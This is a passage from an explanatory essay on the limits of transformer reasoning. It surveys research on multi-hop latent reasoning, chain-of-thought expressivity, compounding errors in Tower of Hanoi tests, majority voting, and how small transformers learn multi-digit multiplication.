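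*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) gives an example of a problem that is probably outside TC⁰. Someone puts five balls in a row and repeatedly swaps pairs of them, and the problem is to work out where ball 5 ends up.

With two balls, counting the swaps is enough, because an even number puts both balls back where they started. With three or four balls, the order of the swaps matters, but circuits of fixed depth can still find the answer. With five balls, the problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five balls through arbitrarily many swaps.

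Tracking chess pieces or the values of variables in a program has the same structure. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares it to phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each relation leads from one person to another. Peng and colleagues show that, if a different unproven conjecture is true, transformers also cannot solve certain logic problems of unlimited size, or always determine whether a series of permitted steps leads from one point to another.

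These results apply to inputs of unlimited length and do not show when a particular model will start to fail. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) therefore cautions that the TC⁰ limit does not establish why a model makes errors on a finite test. A model with 80 layers might be deep enough for every sequence its users give it.

### Eight hops in three doublings

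A transformer doesn't always need a separate layer for each hop, because all its positions can work at the same time. Suppose a prompt lists everyone's manager in a large organisation and asks who is eight levels above Ann. At first, each person's entry contains only the manager one level up. The network can then proceed as follows:

1. Each entry looks up its manager's entry and copies the name there, which gives the person two levels up.
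2. Each entry looks up the entry of the person two levels up and copies the name there, which gives the person four levels up.
3. Each entry does the same with the person four levels up, which gives the person eight levels up.

Ann's entry now contains the answer. Another three rounds would reach 64 levels up, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. In a language model, each manager's entry has to come before the entries of the people they manage, because a position cannot use information from later positions. Chen's task prevents this doubling by making each hop depend on a question that is not available to the earlier positions.

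Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a task that repeats the lookup an induction head performs. In "baebcabebdea", the previous "a" was followed by a "b", and the last "b" before that one was followed by a "c", so two hops from the final "a" lead to "c". They prove that a transformer can take *k* hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down, so five layers are enough for eight hops.

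Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers on chains of up to 16 hops. Four-layer networks did well on up to four hops, five-layer networks on up to eight, and six-layer networks on up to 16, as the formula predicts. The networks' attention patterns resembled the doubling method. For this task, at least, training produced a solution about as efficient as the one the theorists had designed.

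Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) apply a similar idea to the five-ball problem in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one, so a network can merge them in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. They prove that *d* layers are enough for sequences of up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 rearrangements, or about 55 for a 32-layer model and 220,000 for an 80-layer model.

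They then trained transformers with between 6 and 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five items. For each depth, they recorded the longest sequence that the best network could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The results were close to the line

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

where *d* is the number of layers and *n* is the length of the sequence. Six layers were enough for about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 313, so roughly five extra layers doubled the length. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven rearrangements.

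Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for checking whether two points in a network, such as a road network, are connected. The proof is less relevant to real models because the transformer needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space for *n* points, or 262,144 tokens for 64 points.

The theory therefore supports critics of transformers by establishing a real limit, but that limit can be so high that it matters only for very large problems. It doesn't explain why Pruthi's networks failed with only two functions, and it wouldn't explain why a large language model failed to answer a two-hop question.

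### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show that a model took both hops. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out that the year was 1984 and then find that the United States was the host. But it might also answer "United States" because it has often seen that phrase near Johansson's name. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts.

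To make a better test, they removed questions if the person or place in the question appeared with the answer in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They gave the remaining 7,232 questions to 41 language models. They counted an answer only if the model knew both separate facts, and they didn't let the model write the bridge entity.

Without writing out their steps, the best models correctly answered about 80% of questions in which the bridge was a country, such as "What is the national anthem of the country where a certain university is?" That figure comes from a small sample of 166 questions. The models correctly answered only about 6% of questions in which the bridge was a year, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born?" Models did much better across the different kinds of bridge when they could write out their steps. Larger models were only slightly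 better at answering without written steps.

We would expect a model with one general method for chaining lookups to do about equally well with countries and years. The results suggest that these models could chain some facts but had not learned a method that worked for all of them. The models were among the best in 2024, so current ones may do better.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey found direct evidence of two-hop reasoning inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing which internal components contributed to its answers. According to Balesni and colleagues, the model had both real two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits. A single answer could therefore come partly from reasoning and partly from association.

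### Teaching models new facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They created 693 fictional couples and gave one member of each couple a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They trained four language models, including GPT-4o, on these facts, with the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents. For 450 of the couples, the training data also contained questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" with the correct answers. The researchers then asked the same kind of question about the other 243 couples.

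The models had learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out their steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance.

Storing the facts in the wrong order does not seem to fully explain the models' failure. If that were the only problem, about half of the pairs should have been in the right order by luck, and the models should have answered at least half of the questions correctly. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to store marriages in its lower layers and birthplaces in higher ones, but its accuracy stayed at chance. Training the network to represent the bridge entity in a middle layer did not help either.

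The result changed when the model had learned one of the two facts in its original training. In another experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without written steps. It had learned more than 99% of the new facts but knew only about 65% of the older ones, which limited its score.

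Models also had some success when both new facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The result for training documents is harder to interpret, because Russ and Showing repeatedly appear together and a model might learn to associate them directly.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how a model represents the bridge entity. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to represent "Hay" in a way that makes it output her name, while learning where Hay was born trains it to use "Hay" as an input. These two representations may not match, in which case the model can't use the result of the first lookup to start the second. Writing the name out removes the mismatch because the model then reads the name as an input. This is only a hypothesis, and it does not obviously explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference.

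The experiments by Balesni and colleagues are evidence about learning rather than the architecture, because the same architecture succeeded with other facts. Their training data may also have contained too few two-hop facts for the models to learn a general method. In 2024 Wang and colleagues published experiments on "grokked" transformers, small networks that generalise only after training for far longer than it takes to memorise their data. According to Balesni and colleagues, these networks learned to take two hops, but their success depended heavily on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. Balesni's data had only one two-hop fact for every two single facts. Even the grokked networks that learned a general method failed on out-of-distribution examples.

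### How much data two hops require

*The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of when networks can combine facts. Suppose Ann's mother and Bill's aunt are the same person. If the training data give the same profession and birthplace for "Ann's mother" and "Bill's aunt", a network may learn to treat the two phrases as interchangeable. If it then learns the hobby of Ann's mother, it can also give the hobby of Bill's aunt. The "coverage" of a set of training data consists of every question that such substitutions can connect to a training example. A network that generalises only by substitution has no basis for answering questions outside this coverage.

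They tested this with 50 tokens and two random tables. The network had to look up two tokens in the first table, then look up the result and a third token in the second. In one experiment, they trained an eight-layer transformer on 10,000 of the 50³ = 125,000 possible inputs. It learned fastest on inputs where many training examples supported the necessary substitution. On inputs outside the coverage, its accuracy stayed at 2%, the same as guessing. When the network succeeded, its internal vectors for interchangeable fragments were close together, as expected if it was treating them as the same.

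Chang and colleagues derived and confirmed that the amount of training data needed for two hops grows at least with the square of the number of tokens. Going from 50 tokens to 10,000 would therefore require at least 40,000 times as much data. Using a network with 20 times as many parameters did not reduce the amount of data needed. Networks also had trouble when one token affected the answer by two different routes, because they represented the same intermediate result differently in different contexts.

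These numbers would be very discouraging if all knowledge were like a random table, but the researchers made the tables random so that a network could not use any other regularities. They recognise that a network can also generalise by using the properties of an operation, or by reusing one operation in several places. Exoo's network, for instance, could add pairs of numbers missing from its training data because addition follows a pattern. The coverage principle is most relevant to arbitrary facts, such as who is married to whom, where knowing one fact is little help in predicting the next.

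### How deep latent reasoning goes

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can take without writing anything down. Their task is like finding the right line at a central railway station, where several lines of equal length begin. The prompt lists the links between stops and gives the last stop on one line, and the model has to name the first. All the lines look alike from the station, so the model has to trace the right one, most naturally by working backwards from its last stop.

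The researchers trained each model on lines of a single length and gave it feedback only on its final answer. They could not train GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, so they turned off its hidden written reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Method | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
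| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

This measure is generous because a model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance for at least one line count, even if it made many errors. More capable models improved more at handling many lines than at tracing long ones.

When Xu and colleagues trained models directly on lines of length six, seven or eight, the models never did better than guessing. But models trained only on shorter lines could sometimes trace lines of these lengths, up to a maximum of eight. A model training on long lines gets no useful feedback until it carries out every step correctly, so it has little chance of finding the method. Once a model has learned the method on shorter lines, it can repeat it for a few more steps.

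Two comparisons support this explanation. Xu and colleagues report that Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long problems, and that these networks learned to search at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out each step, it learned to trace lines of length 20 after only 20 training updates. The architecture can therefore express deeper latent reasoning than the models in the table learned. Sanford's formula implies that eight layers are enough for up to 127 hops on the induction-head task, although that task is not identical to this one.

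It isn't clear which kind of training is more like that of a real language model. Ordinary text contains many short chains of reasoning as well as long ones, which should help in the same way as Saparov's mixture. But GPT-5.4 had presumably trained on plenty of such text and still reached only seven steps. The test covers only one kind of puzzle and no models released since then. Xu and colleagues say they don't know whether the same limits apply to other tasks.

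*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) finds a similar pattern in problems like the one with five balls. For some of these problems, theorists know the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can achieve on long inputs. Small transformers that had to answer immediately fell to this level as the inputs got longer, while those that wrote out their steps solved the problems at every length tested. Larger reasoning models also fell to this level without their written steps. So the theoretical limit seems to matter in practice when a problem requires many steps that build on one another and has no shortcut.

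### Reusing layers

Looped transformers gain depth by running the same layers several times. A typical design has some initial layers, a repeated block, and some final layers. It can pass whole vectors back to the start of the block, whereas a model that writes out its steps has to convert them into words. Passing vectors makes the looped model more flexible, but also means nobody can read its intermediate steps.

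Merrill and Sabharwal design a looped transformer that can track five balls through any number of rearrangements. It repeats a block of eight layers, then finishes with another nine. For 1,000 rearrangements it repeats the block ten times, so it performs 8 × 10 + 9 = 89 layers of computation with the weights of only 17. A million rearrangements take 20 repeats, or 169 layers. Some problems would probably still be too hard for a network that loops this few times. If another widely believed conjecture is true, one of them is working out the output of an arbitrary circuit.

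Looping could also help with two-hop questions. If the repeated block stores the facts about both *Imagine* and Lennon's marriage, their order no longer matters, because the network can find Lennon on one pass and Ono on the next. But Balesni's models still failed when the facts were in the right order, and Xu's small transformer did no better with more layers. Some networks that failed to generalise in the COGITAO experiments could already repeat their layers. Looping gives a network more chances to chain steps, but the network still has to learn how to pass the result of one step to the next.

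## What written intermediate steps add

A model can also reuse its layers by writing out its steps, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. Suppose it has to follow a ball that starts in place 5 through a series of swaps. After "swap places 2 and 5" it writes 2, and after "swap places 2 and 3" it writes 3. Each pass needs only the last number written and the next swap, so the thousandth swap takes no more layers than the first. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence.

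Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates in about T written steps. In their design, the codes that mark each token's position also list the circuit's gates in order. At each step, attention fetches the values of the next gate's two inputs, a small network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down. Later steps can then use this value as if it were part of the original input. Each pass therefore has to compute only one gate, even if the circuit is thousands of gates deep.

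The proof also helps explain a 2022 experiment in which Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots instead of intermediate steps. The model did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave it extra passes but recorded no intermediate results for later passes to use.

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, far less than the vectors that a looped transformer passes from one repeat to the next. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that looped transformers can match deterministic written steps with the same number of repeats, and can do more when the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

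### How much a given number of steps allows

The benefit of writing intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with input length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what transformers can compute with different numbers of steps, assuming some widely believed conjectures.

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can solve |
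|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably excludes following five balls through any number of swaps |
| About log *n* | Little more, and no known reasoning problem becomes solvable |
| About *n* | Any process that moves between a fixed number of states, such as the arrangements of five balls |
| About *n*² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
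| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It includes sorting a list and solving a set of linear equations.

The proof by Li and colleagues shows why a few steps add so little. If a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts. A circuit could check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows from the tokens before it, so the ten steps add hardly any depth. With 1,000 tokens there are about 10³⁰¹ possible texts, far too many to check this way.

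With no limit on the number of written steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines a method in which the transformer writes down what the machine does at each step, including which way it moves along the tape. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, recovers the symbol at that position from the written record, and applies the machine's rule.

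These results concern expressivity and assume an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text, and attention that considers only the best-matching positions. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed but allow a different network for each input length. Simulating any Turing machine also requires a context of unlimited length, while real models can read only a limited amount of text at once. Even *n*² steps can be impractical, since a problem of 10,000 tokens would take 100 million passes.

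Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to check that the benefit comes from reading the steps back, not just from the extra information about the task that worked steps provide in training. They trained some of the networks to predict the intermediate results without reading them back. On long sequences of rearrangements of five items, only the networks that could read their steps did well. Those without written steps usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing.

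If a transformer writes enough intermediate steps, its fixed depth is no longer a good reason to say that it cannot express an algebraic or compositional procedure. Critics have to argue instead that training does not produce the right steps or that the model does not carry them out reliably.

### How small errors add up

A long chain of steps can fail even if each step is easy. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, then it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*.

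The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disk, and ten disks take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves.

| Accuracy per move | Chance of completing 1,023 moves | Moves at which the chance falls to half |
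|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

In 2023 LeCun used assumptions like these in a talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means producing one token after another). The same arithmetic also supports a more optimistic conclusion, because raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up on a test of single steps but makes the achievable chain ten times as long.

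Correcting errors also changes the calculation. Suppose a model with 99.9% accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors without introducing new ones. Its effective accuracy is then 99.99%, and its chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle rises from 36% to 90%. But if one error makes the next more likely, *pⁿ* based on the accuracy of the early steps will overestimate the chance of success.

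### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models break down on long puzzles. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the basic task. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves.

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves. In Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces swap sides along a line, it collapsed with four pieces of each colour (24 moves). In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. Most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, involves rearranging stacks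 of blocks.

Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were well under their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no meaningful difference to their performance. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning abilities do not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

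A constant error rate per move would not produce such a sudden collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, a constant error rate would let it solve 66% of eight-disk puzzles, but it almost always failed at them. Solution length is even worse at explaining the failures on River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are scarce on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

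The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. It argues that the failures came mainly from the tests' design, and it is partly right.

The point about output limits applies only to the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens, which is within the models' 64,000-token limit, and 13 take 82,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before this limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one repetition of the experiment, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues later removed the results for more than 12 disks, but they pointed out that with eight disks the first error came at around move 40. Cutting an answer short would leave it incomplete, but it would not explain a wrong move so early.

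Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs, a three-person boat is too small, and the original study had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, but the failures on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved, remain.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a few trials, they were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the general procedure, or at least recall a famous program. But a computer would carry out the 32,767 moves, so the result doesn't show that the models could follow the procedure themselves, which is what Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test. Their main finding stands, but the result weakens their interpretation of it, because a model can have the rule and still not use it reliably.

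Another objection was that the models failed because they pick each token partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, it collapsed sooner, at 8 disks instead of 9 in Tower of Hanoi and at 4 blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World. Random choice was therefore not the main cause, but small errors could still have accumulated, because the most likely token can be wrong.

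*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse in a modified version of the puzzle. The models had to write only the first moves of a ten-disk solution, and the disks were labelled randomly so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, following the curve predicted by the paper's theory that small errors accumulate. The good fit does not rule out other explanations, but it shows that a sudden collapse is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested are also several generations old, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed do not indicate where current models would fail.

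### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated carrying out a plan from devising one. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then gave them one word at a time and asked for the running total. If "apple" is 30 and "chair" is −12, the correct total is 30 after "apple" and 18 after "chair". The models did not have to work out what to do or recall any facts.

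Nearly all the models got the first total right. But when they had to answer without written steps, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, and making the models larger did not prevent this. The researchers call the effect self-conditioning. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals that may be another wrong total.

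Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their developers had trained them with rewards for success and not only to continue text. Another is that the models could not see their reasoning from previous turns, so they worked on each turn more independently. Asking a model to check its own answers did not completely solve the problem.

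Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even very large models managed no more than six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. The last column of this table uses the compounding formula to estimate how often each reasoning model made an error, assuming errors were independent and uncorrected.

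| Model | Numbers added at 80% accuracy | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These models were all available in 2025, and the differences between them are too large to attribute to a limit that all transformers share. However, the test is easier than a truly serial problem, because a model can add the numbers in groups and in any order. Real tasks also involve many possible actions, so a model that does well on this test may still do poorly on them.

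### A million moves without an error

Five months after the Apple study, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a perfect solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model.

Each move in this puzzle is easy for someone who knows the strategy. With an even number of disks, the smallest disk moves one peg to the right every other move, going from the last peg back to the first. In between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The system worked as follows:

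1. For each move, a program made several separate calls to the model, each containing the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model answered with one move and the arrangement that would result from it.
3. The program discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then used the winning arrangement for the next move.

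Starting afresh for every move meant that the model never saw a long history of its own mistakes. Voting removed most of the remaining errors. If a model is right with probability *p*, every wrong vote goes to the same alternative, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With 99.9% accuracy on each move and a required lead of three votes, voting selects a wrong move about once in a billion times. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly is then about 99.9%, compared with about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ without voting.

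This calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent. They mostly were. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But the model had repeated trouble with some situations, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong.

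Voting also worked because each vote covered a single move. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on complete answers helped only a little. Two attempts at a long solution may go wrong in different places and so rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each answer.

The system relied heavily on structure outside the model. People chose the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and a program kept track of the disks, counted the votes and controlled when to move to the next step. Meyerson and colleagues note that models often suggest the same strategy when nobody provides one, but they did not test whether a model could organise the work itself. Voting also works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is consistently more likely, more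 votes make it more certain to win.

Even so, the result is strong evidence against the view that models fail long Hanoi puzzles because they cannot apply a general rule. A small model applied the same rule to more than a million different arrangements, accurately enough for simple voting to remove its errors. It was not reliable enough to do this in one long attempt.

### Steps unlike those in training

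Voting does not help if the model has learned the wrong steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that written reasoning imitates the chains in a model's training data and breaks down on problems that differ from that data.

They tested this by training transformers from scratch on two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the transformer wrote out the intermediate result.

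The networks were perfect on the combinations they had trained on. In one test, they had to rotate twice after training on shifting twice, shifting then rotating, and rotating then shifting. They got 0.01% of these problems completely right. When the test included an operation they had never seen, they got none right.

The written steps could also be wrong when the answer was right. Shifting and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then shifting. Networks trained on only one of these orders always answered questions about the other correctly but with the wrong intermediate steps. They had apparently written out the steps for the order they were trained on instead of the one in the question.

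This result looks inconsistent with the earlier experiment on functions that replaced letters, where small transformers got nearly all new sequences right when they wrote out each result. The difference is probably due to the variety of the training examples. Zhao's networks had seen at most three combinations of two operations, so little in their training required them to learn each operation separately. Zhao and colleagues also found that the networks learned the new combination quickly after a small proportion of examples of it, around 0.015%, was added. This suggests that they had already learned most of what the task required.

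Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on test data than on training data. The limit is roughly

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ

where *B* is the largest possible error on one example and Δ measures the difference between the two sets of data, from 0 to 1. If the test contains only combinations that never appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest error that is possible. The theorem therefore allows a model to fail on new combinations, but it does not predict that it will.

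The researchers also tested two pretrained models, Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and report that written reasoning again became less effective as problems differed more from the training data. It is less clear that large models break down as completely as the small networks did. GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers from one of Sinha and colleagues' random word lists, which it could not have memorised, but addition is a very familiar procedure. The failures on River Crossing fit Zhao's account better, if that puzzle is rare in training data. Testing this account properly on a large model would require knowing which procedures its training data contained, and for most leading models only the developers can check.

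## Learning a procedure that extends to longer problems

Zhao's networks wrote out the wrong steps when they had to combine operations in a new way. A network can also learn a procedure that works only up to a certain problem length. Long multiplication uses the same rules for thirty-digit numbers as for three-digit ones. Some setting of a network's weights may carry it out at both lengths, but many settings that fail on long problems fit a training set of short ones equally well, and training may settle on one of those. Researchers have studied this failure mostly through arithmetic, especially multiplication.

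### What multiplication requires

Long multiplication works column by column from the right. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the total for column *k* is

tₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The digit to write down is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10, and the carry is the number of whole tens. For 12 × 34 = 408, the calculation looks like this:

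| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 1×4 + 2×3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

We can also draw long multiplication as a graph, with arrows from pairs of input digits to their products, from the products to the column totals, and from each total to the next through the carry. When both numbers have four digits, the units digit of the answer depends on only two input digits. The thousands digit depends on all eight, through four products in its own column and six more that can affect the carry. Changing the last digit of an input can even change the first digit of the answer. For example, 3 × 33,333,333 is 99,999,999, but 3 × 33,333,334 is 100,000,002.

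Some digits of the answer are much easier to guess than others. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured how much of the uncertainty about an output digit *Y* disappears when one knows some of the input digits *X*:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The last digits of the two numbers determine the answer's last digit, and the first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. For the tens digit, the best pair of digits removes only about 10%. For the middle digits of a four-digit by four-digit problem, Dziri and colleagues list no pair that removes even 1%. A learner that picks up one useful clue at a time will therefore make quick progress at both ends of the answer and almost none in the middle.

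### The "Faith and Fate" experiments

In early 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Dziri and colleagues found that accuracy was near perfect on the smallest problems and fell to almost zero as the problems approached five digits by five digits. GPT-4 did better when given worked examples that showed every step, but its accuracy still fell towards zero on larger problems.

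To see whether the models only lacked practice, the researchers trained GPT-3 further to give direct answers to most of the 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to three digits by three or four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Sixty passes through the training data, which cost $50,000, brought no late improvement. The researchers also trained GPT-3 to write out the steps of long multiplication for problems of up to three digits by two, and again it was almost perfect at familiar sizes and failed at larger ones.

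Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training. For each step a model wrote, they checked how often the whole chain of calculations leading up to it appeared in the training data. Chains from correctly answered problems appeared significantly more often than chains from wrongly answered ones. The model trained to write steps also made at least one error in its written work on 82.3% of the four-digit by two-digit problems it answered correctly. Its training data had included no problems of that size.

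The first finding is only a correlation, and problems with common fragments might be easier for other reasons. The second is harder to explain in other ways, because a model that got its answers by following its written steps would not so often reach the right answer after a wrong step. The researchers suggest that the model they tested may have remembered some products from its original training.

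They also argued that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks, partly because small errors compound over many steps. But they acknowledged that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. Their experiments are therefore evidence only about what transformers learn from the kinds of training they tried. In one experiment that looked especially discouraging, they trained GPT2-XL, an older model, from scratch on about 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit problems.

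### A small network that learns to multiply

Two years later, a much smaller network learned to multiply four-digit numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 problems, about one in a thousand of the possible four-digit pairs. They wrote all the numbers with the units digit first.

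With standard training, in which the network saw only questions and answers, it got about 1% of the answers right, but 81% of the individual digits. A 12-layer network did no better. The networks soon learned the units, tens and leading digits, and eventually the hundreds digit, but never the four digits in between, for which simple clues are least useful.

The researchers then trained the two-layer network with implicit chain of thought, a method developed by Deng and colleagues. At first, each training example included the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48, then 360, then the running total of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then had to compute internally the steps it had previously output, and it got all 1,000 test problems right.

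Bai and colleagues looked inside the network to see how it did this. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and on the carry from the columns to the right. Attention heads in the first layer each attend to a pair of digits and store information about their product at some position in the text. When the network outputs the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer collect this information from the positions that hold the relevant products. The researchers could also read the column totals from this network's internal vectors much more accurately than from those of the network with standard training.

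If the network with standard training lacked only these column totals, teaching it to represent them should be enough. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = usual prediction loss + λ × (average squared error in predicting the column totals)

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without any written steps in its training data. The architecture and the problems were unchanged, so the earlier failure must have come from the training signal.

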